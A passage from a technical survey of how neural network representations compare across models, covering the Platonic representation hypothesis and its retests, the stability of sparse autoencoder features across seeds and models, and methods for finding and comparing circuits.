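A high value means that the pairs that are most alike on one dataset are also most alike on the other, even if the scores themselves change. For example, if three pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on animals and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 on flowers, the consistency is 1 even though every score is 0.2 lower on flowers.

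Consistency averaged 0.756 across all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. A ranking on one dataset is therefore a fair guide to the ranking on another, with many exceptions. Rankings on aircraft photographs and on medical images agreed poorly with those on almost every other dataset.

To see what affects consistency, the researchers repeated the calculation for subsets of model pairs, such as pairs of one supervised and one image-text model. The training objective made the largest difference. Relations among self-supervised models were the most stable from dataset to dataset, and those between supervised and image-text models were the least stable. Models of similar size were somewhat more consistent with each other than models of different sizes. Convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly, although comparisons between the two architectures were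 slightly less consistent.

The training objective, rather than the training data, probably explains why pairs that combined an ImageNet-21k model with a model trained on a larger dataset had low consistency. These pairs also combined supervised models with mostly image-text models, so their objectives differed too. The group trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k included several objectives and did not show the same pattern. This conclusion applies only to large and varied datasets, because training on less diverse data noticeably changed consistency.

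Image-text models were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture or data. Self-supervised models were less similar, but their similarities were more consistent across sets of images. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so its similarity to other models changes when the images fall outside those categories. Two other explanations they mention are that the activations of self-supervised models usually came from a layer that may be further from the training task, and that these models' training tasks are unusually varied. The variety could raise the measured consistency by itself, because a correlation tends to be higher when the scores cover a wider range.

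The study also tested whether models that perform equally well have similar representations. They generally did on datasets with a single kind of object, such as flowers, but on ImageNet-1k the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low similarity. Photographs of varied scenes may let models recognise an object in different ways, for instance by its shape or its usual surroundings.

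### Studies that vary one factor

Small models take so little compute to train that researchers can run controlled comparisons. Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and amount of data, and varied how many training examples the two shared, from none to all. They did this with image classifiers, small language models and variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images. CKA generally rose with the overlap, both on new inputs similar to the training data and on unfamiliar ones, with some exceptions only among the autoencoders.

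Changing the task without changing the data is harder, because a different task usually comes with different examples. Li and colleagues solved this by creating images that each contain a shape and a digit and vary in colour. Every network saw the same images, but the labels differed:

| Overlap between tasks | What the two networks learned to name | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | One named the shape, the other the digit | 8 and 10 |
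| Partial | Each named two properties, one of them shared | 80 and 80, or 80 and 100 |
| Complete | Both named shape, digit and colour | 800 and 800 |

CKA rose with the overlap between the tasks, so a shared task can make representations more similar even when the data is constant. However, the tasks also became more detailed as the overlap grew. A network that only names shapes can discard the digit and the colour, while one that distinguishes 800 categories has to keep everything. Part of the rise in CKA could therefore come from how much information each network must keep. Comparing two shape-naming networks with each other, and two 800-category networks with each other, would help to separate these effects.

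The amount of shared data and the number of shared categories do not always affect similarity in the same direction. When Li and colleagues gave two classifiers more categories in common, and therefore more images, CKA usually rose, but it fell on new images from two of the datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) varied the strength of adversarial training. This method alters training images slightly in ways designed to cause mistakes, so that the network learns to resist such changes. Jones and colleagues (2022) had found that networks trained this way on ImageNet had very similar representations, and concluded that studying one could stand in for studying all of them.

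The new study confirmed with four similarity measures that representations on ImageNet became more alike as the training changes grew larger. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures, a form of neighbour overlap, rose significantly. The networks' predictions on ordinary ImageNet photographs agreed less often than before. Robust networks are less accurate on these photographs, which tends to lower agreement, but lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the drop. When the researchers replaced each robust network's last layer with a newly trained one, the networks agreed more even though their accuracy fell further. The disagreement therefore came largely from the original last layers, which turned similar representations into different predictions.

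Networks can also be compared without common inputs by testing each on its own task before and after damaging it. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to tell apart either two digits that look very different or the similar digits 7 and 9. They then replaced every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. Networks trained on the easy task stayed fairly accurate, while those trained on the hard task did no better than guessing. The networks trained on the hard task therefore depend more on the exact sizes of their weights. Since the training images also differed, the experiment does not separate the effect of the task from that of the data.

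### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world as they become larger and more capable, whatever type of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. In this analogy, text and images are two shadows of the same reality. If the hypothesis is true, differences in training data should matter less as models improve.

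One argument for it is that capable models must handle many tasks, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Huh and colleagues also suggested what the models might converge to. Some training methods pull together the activations of items that occur together and push others apart. Under ideal conditions, the dot product of the activations for two items x and y then equals, up to a constant,

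log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

where P(x, y) is the probability that the items occur together, and P(x) and P(y) are their separate probabilities. The quantity is high for items that occur together more often than chance would predict. If photographs and texts record the same events, models of both kinds might arrive at similar values.

Bangachev and colleagues object that these frequencies may differ between datasets and between modalities, for example because people rarely write down what is obvious in a picture. They add that the formula assumes representations with far more dimensions than real ones have, and that its relevance to ordinary language models is unclear.

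Huh and colleagues drew the original evidence from the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs that Koepke and colleagues later examined. They compared language models of increasing ability with several families of vision models and reported the highest neighbour overlap over all pairs of layers, using ten neighbours. Better language models had higher overlap with the vision models. CKA showed only a very weak trend, so their evidence was mainly the neighbour overlap.

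### The 2026 retest

Stronger language models are usually wider and deeper, which inflates similarity scores. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the original comparison in 2026 with calibrated scores, using the same 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairs of language and vision models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language models' ranking by ability, before and after calibration.

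| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to close neighbours (CKNNA) | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The raw correlation for CKA can be high even though the trend reported in 2024 was very weak, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much. After calibration, the trends in CKA and Procrustes distance largely disappeared, while neighbour overlap was almost unaffected, as expected from its low chance level. The retest therefore removed support that later studies had drawn from CKA and similar measures, but left the original paper's main evidence in place.

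Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the models agree on the distances between close neighbours. They used a version of CKA that counts only very similar inputs, and found no agreement above chance. They therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not necessarily on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement. This claim follows from the Platonic hypothesis but does not imply it.

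A test with video gave a similar result. Neighbour overlap between video and language models rose with ability, but only for the two largest video models. The smaller ones apparently limited the overlap, however good the language model was. Calibrated CKA did not rise with ability.

### What the later studies add

Koepke and colleagues dispute that the surviving agreement is local. An input's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024, and in a collection that sparse they may share little more than a broad category with the input. Because the models' neighbours overlap far less in a collection of millions, they argue that the models agree on broad categories but not on finer similarities. They also found that agreement rises with language ability but levels off for recent models.

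*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* raises a different objection. Neighbour overlap measures only which inputs are related, while CKA also measures how strongly. By moving from neighbour overlap to CKA, the retest changed both the scale of the comparison and the kind of agreement it required. To separate these changes, the paper uses a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. It is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all n inputs. Each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common.

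All 204 model pairs had more links in common than chance would produce, and the score generally rose with ability, much as neighbour overlap did. The researchers then made the measures stricter by giving each shared link a weight:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

Here D_X and D_Y are the scaled distances between the two inputs in each model, and a smaller τ requires closer agreement between them. If the distances differ by 10%, the link has a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At those three settings, neighbour overlap fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree measure fell to 83%, 35% and 6%. The rise with ability also weakened for both measures, which is more informative than the lower scores because any mismatch in distances must lower the scores as τ shrinks.

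The study concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole collection, and much less on distances. The finding about distances fits the retest. The claim about the whole collection is weaker than it sounds because it relies on a minimum spanning tree. Such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. This overlap helps to explain why the local and whole-collection measures correlated at 0.968 across model pairs. Both measures also used the same 1,024 inputs, so the result does not resolve the objection about sparse collections.

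Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why neighbours would agree when distances do not. They assume that every item has a small set of attributes, such as "animal" or "outdoors", and that a model represents the item as a sum of directions, one per attribute, plus some noise. The set of attributes is the same for all models, but each model has its own directions and gives each attribute its own strength. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the dot product of two items is approximately

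Σ m₁ᵢ m₂ᵢ, summed over the attributes i that both items have

where m₁ᵢ and m₂ᵢ are the strengths of attribute i in the two items. Items that share many attributes are then close together in every model, whereas the exact distances depend on the strengths, which vary from model to model.

To test this, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each model, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between these features than between the original activations, especially for pairs of models with different modalities. The explanation predicts this, but the autoencoders may also have raised the overlap by discarding noise. The models had at most four billion weights, far fewer than the largest current ones.

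In November 2026, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* revisited whether the trend continues in newer language models. It compared 21 of them with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and measured the language models' ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Image collection | Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Short, written by a model | 0.26 |
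| WIT | Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| DOCCI | Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened | The same captions cut to about a tenth | 0.59 |

The trend was clearest with the DOCCI captions, and calibration did not change it. It also held when the captions were shortened, so the study attributes it to clean and informative captions rather than long ones. But with only 21 models, the correlations are imprecise. A 95% interval around 0.46 runs from about 0.04 to 0.74, so the Wikipedia and DOCCI results may not really differ. The results also varied with the ability tested. Overlap correlated at 0.73 with scores on ARC, a test of school science, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, possibly because pictures reflect knowledge of what things are like more than skill at arithmetic.

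This finding is consistent with the results from larger collections. The November study again used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so it shows that better language models agree more with vision models at that coarse level. Koepke and colleagues found that neither stronger models nor richer captions produced agreement on fine detail.

In the study, the best overlap between separately trained text and image models on COCO and DOCCI was above 0.3, higher than the overlap between the text and image halves of CLIP, which was trained specifically to match pictures with captions. Pairs of models of the same modality reached about 0.5. Text and image models thus have a good deal in common, but modality still makes a large difference.

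### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models differ in their data even more than most language and vision models do. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. Some take molecules as strings of characters, some take the positions of atoms in space, others take protein sequences or structures, and a few are general language models. Depending on the model, they were trained on small molecules, crystals and other materials, proteins or web text.

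Molecular inputs are easier to pair than photographs and captions. A string in SMILES, a common chemical notation, specifies a molecule's atoms and bonds but not its shape. The small molecules in the test set were close to their most stable shapes, which the bonds largely determine, so the string and the atomic positions carry almost the same information. Using CKNNA, Edamadaka and colleagues found more similarity between string models and atomic models than Huh and colleagues found between language and vision models. Similarity between protein sequence models and protein structure models was nearly twice the best result for small molecules.

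The researchers also found that the better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representation resembled that of the most accurate model. They interpret this as a sign that models are approaching a common representation of physical reality. However, most of these models learned to predict energies and forces, often from the same datasets, so the shared task and data could produce the same trend.

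In their own results, on materials like those in the training sets, models with different architectures but the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture but different data. Ciernik and colleagues found that data played a minor role in vision models, but those models had all trained on large, varied photograph collections, whereas the materials datasets are narrower and differ more in content. The vision study also measured how consistent the similarities were, not how large they were.

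MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and note that it did worse than a leading model on a more varied test. But MACE-OFF was trained on small organic molecules, while most of the models it differed from were trained on materials, so its low similarity to them could reflect that difference in data as much as a lack of generality.

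The results changed when the researchers tested the materials models on larger, more complex molecules, unlike anything in their training data. The models grouped by architecture instead of by training data. They agreed less on close neighbours than they did for familiar materials, but their distance correlation, which compares all the distances in a collection, was higher. The representations were similar largely because they all failed to capture what distinguishes one complex molecule from another. Almost all the models performed poorly on these molecules, and further analysis indicated that their representations contained nearly the same limited information. A higher distance correlation alone is therefore not enough to show that models share a universal representation.

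## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features in different models

Comparing two models neuron by neuron rarely reveals which features they share, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations and compare the features the autoencoders learn. If these differ, the models may have learned different features, or the autoencoders may have divided up similar activations in different ways. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model differ in this way, so researchers need to measure the mismatch within each model before they can interpret a mismatch between models.

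### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. Given a layer's activations h for one token, the encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and the decoder uses these strengths to rebuild h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore a sum of feature directions, weighted by the strengths in z, plus a constant. The function σ sets most strengths to zero and rules out negative ones. A feature fires on a token if its strength is above zero. Training minimises

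‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

where the squared term is the reconstruction error and L_reg is a penalty for using too many features, with weight α.

Autoencoders differ mainly in how they keep the strengths sparse. The earliest type uses a ReLU for σ and penalises the sum of the strengths (the L1 penalty). A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature. GPT-2's residual stream holds 768 numbers per token. In a typical setup for this model, the dictionary has 16,384 features, and 64 of them are active on each token.

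Researchers measure reconstruction quality by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for a reconstruction only as good as always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse. To find out what a feature represents, they usually have a language model describe the texts on which the feature fires, then score how well that description predicts where it fires in other texts.

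### Matching the features of two dictionaries

The order of the features in each dictionary is arbitrary, so a program has to pair up features from the two dictionaries. If both dictionaries belong to the same layer of the same model, it can compare the features' directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most studies count a cosine of at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less, as a match. Matches rarely occur by chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and the best of 16,384 random candidates would reach only about 0.14.

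The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest counterpart, but this can match several features to the same counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) apply it separately to the decoder and encoder directions. They call a feature shared only if both pairings give it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. In a post on the same work, the research group EleutherAI says that this threshold excludes over 99% of the features for which the two pairings disagree.

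Other studies use only the decoder. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defends this choice because the sparsity rule can make two encoder directions similar even when the features don't mean the same thing. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores the sign of the cosine when matching features, so a feature can match one that points in exactly the opposite direction. Since feature strengths are never negative, two such features push the activations in opposite directions.

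Cosine similarities between the dictionaries of two separately trained models mean little, because each model has its own coordinate system and may have a different width. Researchers can instead run both models on the same text and correlate how strongly their features activate on each token. This requires a common tokenizer or a way to match token positions. It can also falsely match different features that tend to activate together, such as a fur detector and a dog-body detector.

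### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. For one layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features in each autoencoder, the two shared 42% of their features. For a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each, they shared 30%.

The algorithm paired most of the remaining features, called orphans, with unrelated ones. For example, one orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner responded to single characters inside longer words, often in other languages. The description of the country-name feature predicted its firing well (a score of 0.87 out of 1), so the feature was not simply noise. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but many orphans had good ones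 too, so a single training run probably misses features that people would find meaningful.

The share of an autoencoder's features that appeared in no other autoencoder fell slowly as more were trained. With nine autoencoders trained on the same Pythia layer, that share was still about 35%, and the trend fitted a curve that levels off above zero. Overlap between autoencoders also fell with larger dictionaries or more active features per token, and it rose with longer training.

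Starting autoencoders from identical weights can hide how much their features differ. One group reported good matches between adjacent layers using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably contributed to the matches.

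Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual feature comes back. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the starting weights. For feature i in one dictionary, they calculated

p̂ᵢ = (number of other dictionaries with a decoder direction at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries), and about 10% were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5%). These results look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the criterion ignores the encoder, which makes it looser, and partly because the dictionaries are smaller.

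Setting a sample of the stable features to zero made the reconstruction much worse, along with GPT-2's predictions when it continued from the reconstructed activations. Removing unstable features had much less effect, even though the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their weaker and less frequent firing. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

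A theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) helps explain why common features recur. Under certain regularity conditions, a dictionary too small for all the features in the activations still recovers any feature whose prevalence exceeds that of the leftover features by a constant factor. Two such dictionaries would then agree on the common features but could differ on the rest.

The type of autoencoder also affects how much dictionaries vary. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2, with the same dictionary size throughout.

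| Type | Features firing per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

ReLU autoencoders were the most stable, which agrees with earlier studies that found over 90% of features shared between small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. ReLU autoencoders reconstruct less well than TopK autoencoders with a similar number of firing features, but this explains at most part of their stability. The ReLU autoencoder with 91 firing features reconstructs about as well as the TopK one with 32, yet has far fewer unstable features.

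Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply, but many features still had descriptions that scored well. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, and it is useful to also check whether the feature reappears across seeds.

### Different features for the same subspace

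An unstable feature can still be part of an accurate description of a layer's activations. Suppose some of the activations vary within a plane. One dictionary might cover the plane with three features at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either dictionary can rebuild any point in the plane exactly, using at most two features. For example, a point at distance 1 in the direction of 0 degrees needs only the 0-degree feature from the first dictionary, or the 60- and 300-degree features from the second, each with strength 1. But the closest features in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match. If the activations are spread evenly in all directions, sparsity favors neither dictionary.

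Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could produce the pattern in GPT-2 by building artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared about 25% of the time.

The unstable features of GPT-2 are also concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, though not nearly as strongly as in the artificial example. Their effective rank was about 59% to 65% of the layer's width, compared with about 80% for the stable features. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap between seeds is expected by chance. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise one dictionary's unstable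 features from their directions alone, which worked almost equally well on dictionaries from other seeds. The researchers accept that this does not prove every unstable feature arises from a choice between equivalent sets of axes.

### Whether more training data helps

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether more training data settles which features a dictionary contains. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of features that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's criterion. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens at once.

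| Model | Type of autoencoder | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Reconstruction hardly improved over the same range. On one measure of how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, a BatchTopK autoencoder for Qwen3-8B scored 0.984 with 5 million tokens and 0.989 with 500 million. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the features have stabilized.

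A looser criterion would have hidden the difference. For Gemma-2-2B with 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features, but the average decoder cosine similarity was only 0.45. Partners with similarity that low can represent quite different things. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, the smaller run's feature responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

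These figures may also overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the autoencoders had started from the same weights.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares different seeds directly and finds the same delay. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest counterpart kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73. Random dictionaries would score about 0.30 in a model with only 128 dimensions.

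More training does not remove the disagreement completely. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the data for their GPT-2 autoencoders from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then settled near 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as both amounts grow, but only if training finds the best dictionary and that dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features. The best dictionary is not unique in the plane example, so two runs could still produce different axes even with unlimited data.

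### Comparing dictionaries from different models

Much of the early evidence for shared features came from Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked whether features that fire together in two models also have similar relations to the features around them, without expecting the two models to have identical dictionaries.

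They paired each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlated most closely with its own over the same tokens. They then discarded features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, and kept only pairs whose most activating tokens shared at least one keyword. In the main analysis, each feature could belong to only one pair. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. They put the decoder directions of the remaining features in two tables, one per model, with paired features in matching rows, and compared the tables using SVCCA and RSA, with each pair of features taking the place of a probe input.

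For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. RSA was lower, at 0.195, but also far above its random baseline of 0.0004. The surviving features therefore had related directions in the two models, but the distances between them agreed only loosely. Groups of features with similar meanings often scored well too. In a comparison of Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, 24 features related to emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. Features for countries also scored well in that comparison, but between two generations of Gemma their score was not significantly above chance.

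The random baseline shows that the pairing is informative, but the result covers only the features that passed the filters, so it cannot show that most of one model's dictionary has a counterpart in the other's. The pairs that the filters removed may involve features that only one model has, or features that the two autoencoders happened to divide differently.

Bangachev and colleagues compared only which inputs are neighbours in each dictionary, so they did not have to match individual features. With ordinary activations, image models trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures had little neighbour overlap with other models. Using sparse features removed most of that gap, but it made a few pairs of image models trained with text less similar.

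### Moving one dictionary to another model

A researcher can also apply a single dictionary to both models, which removes the disagreement between autoencoders. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this with nine Pythia-70m models that van der Wal and colleagues had trained from different seeds. Each model has a residual stream of 512 numbers. McCann trained autoencoders at seven places in the seed 1 model and applied them to the other models' activations at the same places.

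The transfer failed at nearly every layer. From the third layer's output onward, the average explained variance was negative, so the dictionary reconstructed the other models' activations worse than a constant guess would. McCann then used one batch of text to fit the rotation that best maps another model's activations onto those of seed 1, the same calculation as for the Procrustes distance. The unchanged dictionary explained 0.85 to 0.99 of the variance in the rotated activations. The fitted rotations looked like random ones, as one would expect if nothing in training ties the residual streams of different seeds to the same axes.

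Good reconstruction after rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a small model that checks whether brackets match, McCann also gave a dictionary random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98, although the noise contained no features. A rotation that aligned the main directions of variation could therefore restore much of the explained variance even if the models had different features.

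A stricter test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both models. McCann correlated the strengths of each feature in seed 1 with its strengths when the same dictionary processed another seed's activations. Depending on the place in the model, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, when between 15% and 51% of the features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation recovers a good deal of common structure, but much of the firing pattern still differs between seeds.

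Different dictionaries cannot explain that shortfall. The models may have partly different features, or a rotation may be too simple a map between them. The autoencoder may also exaggerate small errors, since a slight change in the activations can push a feature below the level at which it fires. Another concern is that McCann used only about 65,000 tokens to train and evaluate the Pythia dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues still found very few reproducible features in their TopK-type autoencoders at 5 million tokens.

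The result also comes from models of one small size with identical training recipes. By contrast, Sweeney's rotation between two generations of Qwen models explained little of the variation in the second model's activations. McCann's explained variance is a less demanding measure, because it tests how well the dictionary rebuilds the rotated activations, regardless of which tokens they came from. The two results are therefore compatible, but they give little reason to expect that a rotation alone will align models that were trained differently.

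### What a fair test of shared features needs

Any comparison of two models' dictionaries needs a baseline for each model, measured by comparing autoencoders trained on that same model. Suppose a study trains autoencoders on Llama 3 8B and on another model, and finds that 25% of the features match. If two autoencoders trained on Llama agree on only 30% of their features, the 25% match is almost no evidence that the models differ. If agreement within each model were 90%, the same 25% would be strong evidence that they differ. The baseline autoencoders must start from different weights, and should have the same type, size and amount of training data as those in the main comparison.

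Restricting the test to stable features would make it more sensitive. A researcher could train several autoencoders on each model, keep the features that reappear in most of them, and look for matches only among those. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a dictionary built from stable features can reconstruct GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary one. They pooled the features from many runs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. For the unstable features, it makes more sense to compare the subspaces they occupy.

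Researchers also need to align the two models before comparing directions. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the Pythia experiment, McCann recommends reporting the cosine between decoder directions together with the reconstruction before and after rotation. If the models differ by a random rotation, the cosine is informative only after applying that rotation to one of the dictionaries. Researchers should fit the alignment map on some texts, test it on others, and check that it does not work equally well with noise or an untrained model. Crosscoders avoid a separate alignment step by learning one dictionary for both models.

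Even features that match in direction and fire on the same tokens may do different things, because later layers can use them differently. One way to test this is to change the matched feature in each model and compare the effects on the outputs. McCann ran a partial test with three steering vectors from the seed 1 model, for sentiment, names in a sentence and the size of numbers. Adding these vectors to the other models without rotating them disturbed the outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as adding them to the seed 1 model. McCann predicts that the vectors would transfer better if they were rotated first, but leaves this to be tested.

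## Whether two models use the same circuit

Comparing circuits can show whether two models carry out a task in the same way. Researchers first have to find a circuit in each model, then decide which differences matter.

### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers who look for circuits treat a transformer as a graph. Its nodes are the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and the attention heads. An edge links two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. Pythia-410M has 80,581 such edges.

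A much-studied example is indirect-object identification. After "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) pairs each such sentence with a copy that swaps the two names, so the right answer becomes "John".

Activation patching uses these pairs to find which components affect the answer. The researcher runs the model on both sentences and stores the activations, then runs it on the original sentence again with one head's output replaced by that head's output from the swapped sentence. If "Mary" becomes less likely, the model relied on the head's original output. The reverse test inserts one original output into the run on the swapped sentence. If "Mary" becomes more likely there, that output carries information about the answer. Instead of using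 a second sentence, the researcher can ablate a component, which means replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs.

A widely used program called ACDC applies patching edge by edge. It starts with the whole graph and deletes an edge e from the current circuit C if

KL(p_full ‖ p_C without e) < τ

Here p_full is the full model's probability distribution over the next token, and p_C without e is the distribution when only the remaining edges carry their original values. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are and is 0 if they are identical.

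A circuit's size depends heavily on the threshold τ, which the researcher chooses. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that using the next higher or lower threshold on their list changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. At the threshold they chose, their circuits for a copying task in Pythia-410M contained about 4% of the edges, or roughly 3,500.

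ACDC is slow because it needs a separate run for every edge. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once from gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights. With either method, researchers then test whether the circuit is faithful, meaning that it still performs the task when they ablate everything else. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that the result depends on the type of ablation, and that changing the type can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. If two teams find different circuits in two models, the difference may come from their methods.

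### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 of layer 5 in one model need not correspond to head 3 of layer 5 in a model trained from another seed. The layer number is more informative, as Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. A head in layer 5 can use what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, but not what later layers write. But layer 5 is near the middle of a 12-layer model and near the start of a 36-layer one.

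Trott proposes five axes, in place of numbers, on which circuits in different models can correspond, and uses induction heads as an example. These heads help a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token that came before it. The induction head then finds the position marked "A" and copies the token there, "B".

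| Axis | What the two circuits have in common | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Their components do the same job, wherever they are | Researchers have found them in models of various sizes |
| Timing | They form at a similar point in training | They develop along similar paths during training |
| Position | They occupy the same layer, or a similar relative depth | They tend to occur at similar relative depths |
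| Relations | Their components interact with other components in the same way | They work with a previous-token head |
| Configuration | They occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space | Trott cites none |

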